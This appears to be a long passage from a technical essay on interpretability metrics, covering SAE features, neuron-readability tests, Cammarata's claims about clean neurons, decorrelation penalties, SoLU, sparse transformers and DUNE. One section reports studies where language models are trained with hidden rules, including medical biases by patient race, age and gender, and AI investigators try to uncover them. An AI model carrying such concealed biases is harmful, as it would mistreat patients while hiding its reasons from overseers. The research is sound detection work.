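The 26% reduction in active SAE features raises the same question, and Bal's audit showed that SAE directions can look right without having the expected effect. Elimadi zeroed each of the 100 features with the highest attribution and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The median effect on IOI was about the same in both models, while the average was smaller in the robust model for two SAE seeds and larger for the third. The robust model had fewer active features, but there is no clear evidence that the influence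 of each feature differed between the models.

### Clean features can still have many connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) counted the connections between features in a one-layer transformer they trained at Anthropic. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then wrote out the direct weights linking tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model has 2.9 million parameters, but this description of it has 331 million weights.

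Many of these are interference weights, useless or harmful side effects of squeezing many connections through a narrow layer. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight *w* that leads directly to an output, it is

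½ · w² · average of s²p(1 − p)

where *s* is the strength of the weight's source and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the output. Suppose two weights have the same source. One is 2 and promotes a token with a probability of 0.0001, and the other is 0.5 and promotes a token with a probability of 0.2. The smaller weight is 100 times as effective, so a reader who looked only for large weights would pick the wrong one.

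A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when a researcher removes it. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. About 99 million weights remained, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. If we counted only the weights that were helpful to a statistically significant degree, there would still be tens of millions in the whole model.

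As with faithfulness, the number of weights needed depends heavily on how much of the behaviour one wants to keep. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights (about 8 million) account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% (about 45 million) account for 99%. These estimates ignore interactions between weights, so the loss from removing all the other weights at once could be larger than estimated.

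The transcoder's features are generally easier to interpret than the neurons they replace, so a feature-based metric would probably give them a better score. But a description built from these features has more helpful connections than the original model has parameters. Some of the features are polysemantic, and Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, would need far fewer connections.

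## Comparing the metrics with what human and AI readers can explain

A person can count the edges in a circuit without understanding it. A more direct test of readability is to show a person or an AI model how a unit behaves on some inputs, then score how well they predict or describe its behaviour on others. Most of these tests examine one unit at a time. They measure how easily a reader can tell what a unit responds to, but not whether the reader can work out how the network uses that unit.

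### How the tests score a reader

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran on image networks. A participant sees the nine images that excite a unit most and the nine that excite it least, then picks which of two new images also excites it strongly. The unit's score is the share of participants who choose correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

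The human experiment cost $12,000, and Klindt and colleagues automated it. Their program finds the closest match for each new image among the nine most exciting images, then chooses the new image with the better match. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a separate image network. The program predicted people's choices moderately well in the early layers of ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, where the area under the ROC curve reached 0.71. Its predictions were less accurate in later layers.

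The program often answered almost every question correctly, so its accuracy was little help in ranking units. Klindt and colleagues therefore relied on an interpretability index, the average similarity among a unit's five most exciting images. The index can be computed without a reader or a description. A unit scores high if those five images look alike, regardless of how it responds to other images.

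Other tests score a written explanation. Crowd workers usually see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and rate how well a description matches them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description. They instead use the Pearson correlation, over all inputs, between the unit's activation and whether the description applies.

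Unit A in the pentagon network shows how much the choice matters. The next table assumes that every line of text contains exactly one of the five properties, at full strength, and that all five are equally common.

| Test | Result for unit A |
|---|---|
| Choose between a new line that excites the unit most and one that excites it least | Always correct |
| Compare the five most exciting lines | All contain a quotation mark |
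| Rate "quotation mark" against the most exciting lines | Perfect match |
| Correlate "quotation mark" with activity on all lines | 0.71 |

Only the last test shows that the explanation is incomplete. "Quotation mark" accounts for half of the unit's variance (0.71² ≈ 0.5), and the digits, brackets, question marks and web addresses account for the other half.

A description can also be too broad. If a unit fires only on poodles, which appear in 1% of images, and animals appear in 20%, then "animal" fits every image that activates the unit, but its correlation with the unit's activity is only 0.20.

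Scoring all inputs is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that labelling a whole dataset for one explanation, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. Their raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a single rater would produce about 15 false detections for each true one, and even a perfect explanation would score only 0.21.

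They reduced the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 in two ways. First, they showed raters mainly the images that contribute most to the correlation, using an image-and-text model to guess where the concept appears, and reweighted the results. Second, they combined the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1% and an error rate of 13%, the concept is 75% likely to be present if all three raters say it is, and only 6% likely if two of the three do. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases.

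In that study of two vision models, the best explanations were weighted sums of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". They beat newer explanations written by language models, as one would expect if many units respond to several concepts to different degrees.

A unit can have a high correlation score without being monosemantic. If unit A responds to five properties, a weighted sum of all five would describe it perfectly and score 1. Readability depends on the reader's effort, so a fair comparison between networks has to limit the length of the explanations or report that length beside the score.

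### Interpretability and correlation in one image network

Klindt and colleagues tested directly how interpretability relates to correlation. They used 256 neurons from an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the 32,640 pairs, they standardised the two neurons' activations, added them, and computed the interpretability index of the sum. They defined synergy as

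synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

where II is the interpretability index. Positive synergy means that the sum is more interpretable than either neuron alone.

Many pairs had negative synergy, as expected when combining arbitrary neurons, but a substantial fraction had positive synergy. More strongly correlated pairs had slightly higher synergy on average. The same positive relationship appeared in two sets of recordings from macaque visual cortex, one with 449 recording sites and the other with 159 neurons.

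A few pairs of nearly identical neurons could produce the slight positive relationship between correlation and synergy, even if no sum is clearer than its parts. The neurons in such a pair have almost the same most exciting images as their sum, so their synergy is about zero, which is higher than that of the many pairs that lose interpretability when combined. The relationship therefore doesn't necessarily mean that correlated neurons hold pieces of a shared feature.

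Some uncorrelated pairs also had very interpretable sums, and Klindt and colleagues concluded that interpretability is distinct from decorrelation. For example, one unit might respond to faces and wheels and be suppressed by text, while another responds to faces, leaves and text. If the four features are independent and equally variable, and we ignore the ReLU, the units are uncorrelated because their shared response to faces offsets their opposite responses to text. Adding the units cancels the responses to text and doubles the response to faces, so the images that most excite the sum mainly show faces.

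Another of their results supports the usual assumption better. Within this layer, neurons whose activity followed the average of the other neurons more closely had a lower interpretability index, and the relationship was statistically significant.

This measure of shared activity differs from the average pairwise correlation because many weak correlations can add up to a stronger correlation with the neurons' average activity. For example, if all 256 neurons correlated with one another at 0.1, each would correlate with the average of the others at 0.31. Positive and negative correlations also cancel in the average, so the two measures can rank neurons differently. A relationship among the neurons of one layer doesn't show that a network with lower average correlation has more interpretable neurons.

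Klindt and colleagues also compared different axes for the same activations. They used K-means to group images that produce similar activations, and took the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than the neurons, the principal components and the directions of a small SAE. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so they should have been the most readable axes if low correlation were enough.

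K-means worked equally well on the less and more interpretable halves of the neurons, so low scores for individual neurons didn't mean that the layer contained nothing readable. The interpretability scores varied with the axes the researchers examined, while the layer's unit correlations and effective counts stayed the same.

All these comparisons use the automated index rather than human judges. The human data validated LPIPS only in the early layers of a ResNet50 trained on a different dataset. K-means directions also scored higher than neurons in an untrained network, so part of their advantage comes from the images and the architecture, as with the explanation scores of randomised transformers. Training did change what the scores reflected, since colour best predicted responses in the untrained network and object category best predicted them in the trained one.

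### Does scale make units easier to interpret?

In their 2023 study, *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used human participants to test networks including the ordinary ResNet50, a ResNet50 trained on images with captions, and the older GoogLeNet. They concluded that scale alone does not make vision models more interpretable, so we should not assume that a larger network will have cleaner units because it has more of them.

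Recent work on language models suggests the opposite. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, which the blog thezvi quotes at length. Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models have one central meaning, and that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, gives these estimates for "neuron poles", apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation:

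- About 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Arora and colleagues found that circuits can be as sparse in neurons as in SAE features. This is consistent with these results, although a sparse circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons.

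Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated. A neuron that activates positively on quotation marks and negatively on web addresses would have one main job at each pole, but it would still be polysemantic under the definition used in the earlier sections.

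### The cat-and-car neuron

The essay's best-known example is a neuron in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented the neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts because it fired for both cats and cars. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also excite the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

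Pool tables and bullet trains are good evidence for the "V shape" description because "cats and cars" would not have predicted them. A stronger test would apply the scoring rule of Oikarinen and colleagues to both descriptions over a large set of images. A higher score for "V shape" would mean that a reader could predict the neuron better with one concept than with two. If "cats and cars" scored higher, the shared shape would be a less complete explanation.

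Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". In superposition, by contrast, the features that share a neuron are unrelated.

The "do it yourself" neuron is harder to count as having a single meaning than the V-shape neuron. Its history explains how the phrase is connected to "iy", but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to a phrase without that sequence. The reader still needs to learn each offshoot, so a label such as "one main job" may be correct but leave part of the neuron's activity unexplained.

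### Nanda's objection and the GPT-2 XL figures

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work in the essay interesting but said that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also worries that researchers will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, even if they can make sense of some of it.

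In the essay, Cammarata already argues against the first objection. He proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats the meanings as similar. He also argues that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer's lack of a good explanation so far more than a property of the neuron. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, with a technical companion paper to follow.

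The disagreement depends partly on what counts as "unrelated". An ingenious reader can find a phrase that covers almost any two concepts. To check for this, judges could look for one main job in each of a set of real neurons and random combinations of neurons, without knowing which is which. If the random combinations passed nearly as often as real neurons, the criterion would be too loose to show that neurons are special axes. Scoring the judges' descriptions on new inputs, including ones that produce weak activations, would address Nanda's concern about completeness.

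The share of neurons judged interpretable can depend heavily on the reader and the criterion. In 2023, while working at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Working with modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points in either direction.

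The 1.7% and 70% figures probably use different standards. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that in 2023, explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 of GPT-2's neurons, which is also 1.7%. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that standard, since a short description may predict its strongest activations but not its weaker ones. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both better tools and what seems to be an easier criterion, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. The same applies to the jump from 1.7% to 90%, which also involves a different model. Thezvi also considers 1.7% and 90% not directly comparable.

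GPT-2 XL's weights did not change between 2023 and 2026, so on the same text its activations, average correlation and effective unit counts stayed the same. Marshall and Kirchner measured a slow decline of eigenvalues in this model, and that result is the same whether 1.7% or 70% of its neurons are readable. A statistic computed from activations could at best predict how readable a network is to a particular reader under a given standard. To compare two networks, a researcher has to use the same readers, tools and standard for both.

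For the same reason, the 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B are only weak evidence that newer or larger models are more readable. The first is a percentage of neurons and the second is a percentage of poles. If we assume that 81% of Qwen's neurons have two passing poles, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 11, before considering differences in how the researchers judged each model.

### What AI investigators can recover

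Tests of whole models avoid some of these problems because researchers know the answer. They train a model, called a model organism, to have a hidden behaviour, then ask an AI investigator to find it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studies why investigators succeed with some model organisms and fail with others.

The complexity of the hidden rule is a confound. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues examined decide whether to buy a car by following a decision tree with a depth of one to four. If each step is a yes-or-no question, a tree of depth one has two paths and a tree of depth four has up to 16. An investigator therefore has more to discover in a network with a deeper tree, even if both networks are equally orderly inside.

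Rule complexity could also affect activation correlation or the effective unit count, and so create a misleading relationship between the metric and readability. In an invented example, tree depth has a correlation of 0.6 with the effective unit count and −0.6 with the investigator's success. If nothing else links the count to success, the count and success will still have a correlation of −0.36. A researcher might conclude that using fewer units made some models easier to read, when the real cause was their simpler rules.

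Wang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing two versions of each model, both trained with the same rule. They took 80 existing models, 20 for each depth, that had learned from example answers. They then retrained each from the same base model, using preferences between pairs of answers instead.

An agent then tried to infer each rule from observations of the model and the output of one of nine interpretability tools, and was scored on its accuracy on new cases. One tool, the logit lens, shows which words a model's intermediate activations would favour as output. The models that gained most in general knowledge and conversation quality also gained most in how well the logit lens revealed their rule. Changes in these quality measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in this gain.

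The result suggests that damage from training can make a model harder to investigate, although the evidence is correlational. Wang and colleagues did not measure activation correlation or effective unit counts. Their paired design would suit a test of either metric, because a researcher could check whether the metric's change within each pair predicts the change in the investigator's success.

Rules of similar complexity can still differ in how easy they are to discover. Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases when answering medical questions:

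- diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis
- choosing aggressive treatment for young patients
- choosing low doses for Asian patients

Each bias links one patient characteristic to one kind of answer. An AI investigator had 15 turns to question each of 163 models, and another AI model scored its conclusion from 1 to 5. The investigator did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias.

Much of the difference seems to come from the models' written explanations. For biased answers, some models' explanations often mentioned the patient characteristic, while others gave a different reason. When the investigator could read only a model's answers, its success had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how often the model's explanations disclosed the bias. One model can therefore be easier to investigate than another because its explanations disclose the bias more often, even if the two models' internal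 mechanisms are equally hard to read.

Access to internal activity did not always help. All three interpretability tools improved the results for the race bias, but steering models towards honesty lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21. The relationship between model quality and internal evidence also varied by bias. Among models with the race bias, those with higher medical accuracy had more bias-related words in their intermediate activations, with a rank correlation of 0.49. Among models with the gender bias, those with better conversation quality had fewer such words, with a correlation of −0.40. A single correlation across all the models could hide both relationships, so tests of readability metrics should report results separately for each hidden rule.

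## What happens when training pushes on the metrics

Most of the comparisons so far used networks that had not been trained to score well on activation correlation or effective unit count. A researcher who wants a readable network might train for one of these metrics, for instance by penalising correlation. The metric can then stop tracking readability, even if it tracked readability well among ordinary networks.

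### Why a good proxy can fail

Suppose, for illustration, that a score for low average activation correlation has a 0.6 correlation with readability among ordinary networks. The best-scoring of 100 such networks would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the score, and we would expect it to be about 1.5 above average in readability. Choosing by the score still works here because the chosen network comes from the same population in which the researcher measured the relationship.

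If ordinary networks differ mainly in how well they separate features, the metric will track readability among them. Training on the metric produces a different population of networks, because gradient descent favours whichever changes lower the penalty with the least harm to task performance. These changes can include separating features, but also silencing units, making them fire more rarely, dropping features, and mixing features in proportions that cancel. The figure of 0.6 is not evidence about networks that reached a low score in these other ways. Dropout may be an unintended example, since it lowered the effective number of features, possibly while making individual units more polysemantic.

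### A decorrelation penalty in two units

A decorrelation penalty adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = task loss + λ · (average of r_uv² over all pairs of units)

Leon used this penalty with λ = 0.002. To see what it rewards, take two units that carry two independent features, each with variance 1, and ignore the ReLU:

A = f₁ + a·f₂  B = f₂ + b·f₁

The units are monosemantic only if *a* and *b* are both zero. Their correlation is

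r = (a + b) / √[(1 + a²)(1 + b²)]

and the slopes of r² are

- with respect to *a*: 2r(1 − ab) / [(1 + a²)^1.5 · (1 + b²)^0.5]
- with respect to *b*: 2r(1 − ab) / [(1 + a²)^0.5 · (1 + b²)^1.5]

Both slopes are zero whenever *r* is zero, which happens whenever b = −a. The penalty therefore doesn't push units with a = 0.9 and b = −0.9 toward being clean, even though each gets 45% of its variance from the other unit's feature. The same is true of the units rotated by 45 degrees in an earlier section.

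The penalty can even turn a monosemantic unit into a mixed one. Suppose training starts with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0, so A is mixed and B is monosemantic. The correlation is 0.62, and the penalty's slope is 0.59 for *a* and 0.98 for *b*. Gradient descent on the penalty alone therefore changes B faster than A, and with small steps it stops at about *a* = 0.45 and *b* = −0.45. The correlation is now zero, but both units get 17% of their variance from the wrong feature. The task loss may not prevent this, because the next layer can adjust its weights to compensate for the new mixture.

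Training can also lower the penalty by silencing units. A silent unit doesn't vary, so pairs that include it add nothing to the average. If half of a layer's units go silent and the correlations among the others stay the same, only about a quarter of the pairs still contribute, and the penalty falls by about three quarters.

The penalty also responds to chance correlations. On one of his two tasks, Leon computed it on batches of 32 inputs, where even independent units have an expected squared correlation of about 0.03. A pair with a true correlation of 0.18 contributes only about twice as much as an independent pair.

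### What the penalty did in Leon's networks

Leon tested seven mechanisms on two tasks where networks tend to generalise late. In sparse parity, the input is 40 signs and the label is the product of the first three. In noisy XOR, each input has 40,000 numbers and comes from one of four clusters, two per class, and 5% of the training labels are wrong. Besides decorrelation, the mechanisms included two that turned out to matter more:

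- **Homeostasis** raises a neuron's threshold if the neuron fires on more than 12% of inputs, and lowers it if the neuron fires less often.
- **Sparsification** (which Leon calls structural plasticity) keeps only the largest 35% of the weights into the hidden layer, and updates the selection every ten epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

The parity networks reached perfect test accuracy at these points, averaged over the runs that got there:

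| Mechanisms switched on | Epoch |
|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| Homeostasis only | 69 |
| Sparsification only | 43 |
| Homeostasis and sparsification | 22 |
| All seven | 18 |
| All except decorrelation and lateral inhibition | 17 |

Lateral inhibition lowers each neuron's activity according to the average activity of the others. Removing lateral inhibition and decorrelation together did no harm, but removing homeostasis from the full set delayed perfect accuracy to epoch 35, and removing sparsification delayed it to epoch 53.

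On noisy XOR with all connections in place, no network reached perfect test accuracy without homeostasis. With 35% of the connections, seven of the twelve configurations without homeostasis reached it. Decorrelation was not necessary on either task.

Two parity configurations differ only in whether they include the decorrelation penalty, so comparing them isolates its effect. Both leave out homeostasis and include the other five mechanisms.

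| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute correlation | 0.260 | 0.118 |
| Effective rank, as a number of directions | 7 | 11 |
| Dead neurons | 26.8% | 46.5% |
| Specialisation | 0.271 | 0.070 |
| Neurons needed to reproduce the network's decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Epoch of perfect test accuracy | 35 | 35 |

The penalty more than halved the correlation, but the network did not generalise any sooner or use fewer neurons for its decisions. More neurons were dead, as we would expect if training lowered the penalty partly by silencing neurons. The number of effective directions rose, as the identity between squared correlation and the participation ratio would suggest, although Leon's effective rank is based on entropy rather than the participation ratio.

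Specialisation measures how unevenly a neuron divides its activity between the two classes, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a neuron active in only one class. Dead neurons explain only part of the fall in specialisation. Leon also reports purity, the share of a neuron's activity that belongs to its preferred class. With two classes, no live neuron can have a purity below 50%, yet average purity with the penalty was 33%, so the averages must count dead neurons as zero. Among live neurons, purity fell from roughly 76% without the penalty to 61% with it, and specialisation fell from roughly 0.37 to 0.13.

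Even this drop doesn't prove that the penalised network is harder to read. In sparse parity, no single sign gives any information about the label. A neuron that tracks only the first sign is perfectly monosemantic, but it is equally active in both classes, so its specialisation is zero.

The penalty barely reduced correlation when homeostasis was already on. In noisy XOR with 35% of the connections and the other six mechanisms active, it lowered the average correlation from 0.108 to 0.106. Leon concludes that low redundancy can emerge without a direct penalty.

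Homeostasis also pushes on a metric, the firing rate. In the fifteen best parity configurations, the average neuron was inactive on 88% of training inputs, which matches a 12% firing target. But typical neurons were not near that target. About 71% were dead, so the live ones must have fired on roughly 41% of inputs on average.

Effective rank didn't predict which networks generalised, either. On noisy XOR, a network with all seven mechanisms and 35% of its connections had about 185 effective directions and reached perfect test accuracy. A network with all its connections and only decorrelation had about 187 and never reached 90% accuracy.

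Leon did not test readability, either by trying to explain the neurons or by having an AI model score explanations of them. The closest measure, the number of neurons needed to reproduce the network's decisions, did not follow correlation. The parity configuration mentioned earlier with a correlation of 0.051 needed 11 neurons, compared with 7 at a correlation of 0.260. The study is good evidence that regulating activity and connections speeds up generalisation on these tasks, but it can't show that lower correlation makes a network easier to explain.

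### SoLU and the features it may hide

Some researchers have changed networks with readability itself as the goal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity in a transformer's feed-forward layers with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. In a layer of four units, multiplying each value by its share leaves a signal of 4 in one unit almost unchanged if the others are at 0, but shrinks a signal of 1 in every unit to 0.25 in each. Training therefore favors giving a feature its own unit.

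To test the result, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing whether the model used SoLU. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 text excerpts that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%, a gain too large to be sampling error. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the 95% interval for that nine-point gain runs from about −8 to 26 points, so the largest model may not have improved at all.

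SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, restored the performance. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that LayerNorm helped partly by letting hidden features through. If SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many units, LayerNorm can enlarge it again before it reaches the next layer. The feature still affects the output, but someone looking at the activations before LayerNorm would hardly see it.

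One of the researchers checked this informally on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. Hidden features would produce this pattern, though he checked only one neuron and knew which condition each example came from. Elhage and colleagues worried that a reader who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood all the features.

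The choice of measurement point can easily mislead. LayerNorm cancels any factor that multiplies the whole layer, including the total by which softmax divides. A network that used x · exp(x) before LayerNorm would therefore compute the same outputs as one that used SoLU. Its activations before LayerNorm would differ, however, and so could the average correlation and effective unit count measured there.

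In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their test. A neuron's strongest activations show only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. The team had hoped this would predict whether the neuron has one meaning in general, but later experiments made that seem less likely, at least when researchers optimise for clean strong activations. They now call the test "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments". Designing the network to favour large, concentrated activations was enough to weaken the test, even though no training penalty included the interpretability score.

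The case for redesigning the nonlinearity is also weaker than it was in 2022, because Arora and colleagues found sparse neuron circuits in ordinary models.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues tried to simplify the connections between units by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

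They then used 20 simple Python tasks to compare a sparse model with a dense one with similar overall prediction loss. For each task, they learned which nodes they could freeze at their average activation while keeping the task loss below a target. The remaining nodes formed the circuit for that task. The sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges than the dense model's. Deleting a circuit's few nodes from the full sparse model badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

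Part of this gain follows from defining an edge as a non-zero weight between two nodes, because training set most weights to zero. In a dense layer, ten neurons that all read from the same ten channels have 100 edges. If training leaves each neuron only two of those connections, the same 20 nodes have 20 edges. The reader has fewer connections to explain, but the edge count can't be the only evidence of readability because training restricted almost the same quantity.

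Gao and colleagues treat circuit size as only a proxy, which is why they also interpreted three circuits by hand. Two of the three show how edge counts can mislead:

| Circuit | Edges in the explanation | All edges connecting its main components to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 9 | 41 |
| Counting how deeply lists are nested | 4 | 283 |

The nesting circuit is simpler than the string circuit by edge count. But Gao and colleagues think a reader could probably trace the string circuit without examples of the task, and would find the nesting circuit difficult to trace without them. The nesting circuit's edge count also leaves out smaller components with another 1,217 edges.

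Predictions about the model's errors gave better evidence. The averaging mechanism implied the failure on long lists described earlier. It also implied that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a list would inflate the model's estimate of nesting depth, and adding such a comment did make the model close a flat list with two brackets. Setting weights to zero produces a low edge count, but it doesn't ensure that a prediction like this will be correct.

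The manual work covered only sparse models, so it supports the claim that their circuits are readable but doesn't measure how much longer a dense model's circuits would take to explain.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Training on more text improved predictions but generally enlarged the circuits, so a researcher who stopped training early could report smaller circuits from a weaker model.

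### Splitting units without changing the output

SoLU and weight sparsity both change what the network learns. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, instead split the units of a finished network into clearer parts. An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, called the method ELUDe. It works on one unit at a time:

1. Collect the image regions that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each region, multiply every incoming activation by its weight to see which units in the previous layer contributed. Group regions with similar contributions.
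3. Create a sub-unit for each group. If an incoming connection matters mainly to one group, give its whole weight to that sub-unit. If no group stands out, divide the weight equally.
4. Add the sub-units together, which restores the original unit's value exactly.

The next example is invented. The previous layer has separate units for dogs, oceans and violins, whose activations are independent and equally variable. The layer being split has two units:

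A = dog + ocean  B = dog + violin − ocean

A's strongest images show dogs or oceans, so the method splits it into "dog" and "ocean". B's strongest images show dogs or violins. B's ocean connection doesn't matter for either group, so the method divides it equally and produces "dog − ½ ocean" and "violin − ½ ocean".

| Measure | Before splitting | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 | 4 |
| Average absolute correlation | 0 | 0.33 |
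| Participation ratio of the correlation matrix | 2 | 2.5 |

After a unit is split, each sub-unit is easier to label than the original, and the network's output is the same. But a researcher who treated higher correlation or more effective units as signs of entanglement would conclude that splitting had made the network less readable.

Similar redundancy can arise in real networks because the method treats each unit separately and may create the same concept several times. Bağcı and colleagues note that pruning correlated sub-units would reduce this redundancy, but the network's output would no longer be exactly the same.

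They tested the method on DINOv2, an image network, and allowed up to eight times as many sub-units as original units. The coherence score below measures the similarity among the samples that activate a unit most. The simulation score measures how well one concept predicts the unit's activity over the whole image set. The table includes the SAE design with the highest coherence score.

| Version | Coherence | Simulation | Classification accuracy |
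|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE sub-units | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The coherence score is weaker evidence because it is close to what the method optimises. DUNE groups strongly activating examples and splits units so that each sub-unit responds mainly to its own group. The simulation score tripled even though it also covers weak activations, which SoLU's test left out.

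The researchers also tested suppressing sub-units to remove an object, such as a cake, from a model's image captions. At several rates of successful removal, this preserved more of the rest of the caption than suppressing original units or SAE directions did.

These results show that single sub-units are clearer, but a reader of the whole layer could have eight times as many units to examine. The sub-units are active on most inputs, sometimes with negative values, so a reader can't ignore most of them on a given image. Whether the whole layer takes less effort to understand depends on how much of it the reader needs.

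### Judging by an independent test

Researchers who train on a metric should not use it to evaluate readability, though it is still worth reporting as a check that the penalty worked. The same applies to quantities that follow from the metric, such as the participation ratio when training penalises squared correlation, and to anything else the method sets directly, such as firing rates or the number of non-zero weights.

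Evidence for readability should come from a test that a network could fail even if its metric improved. Readers could predict how strongly a unit activates on new inputs, including those that activate it weakly, or use their explanation of the unit to predict errors in the full network. The readers shouldn't know which network was trained with the penalty, and the networks should perform equally well.

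Researchers also have to tune the penalty without using the independent test. If a researcher tries 20 penalty strengths and reports the best readability score, that score will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean even if the strengths make no difference. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the strength using one set of units and tasks, then test it on new training runs with another set.

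Leon's parity networks would suit such a test because the rule is known and the networks trained with and without the penalty reached perfect test accuracy at the same epoch. A reader could examine the seven or eight neurons that reproduce each network's decisions, identify the three signs that matter, and predict how each neuron responds to new combinations of them. With 20 runs of each version, the researcher could then check whether halving the correlation made the neurons easier to explain.
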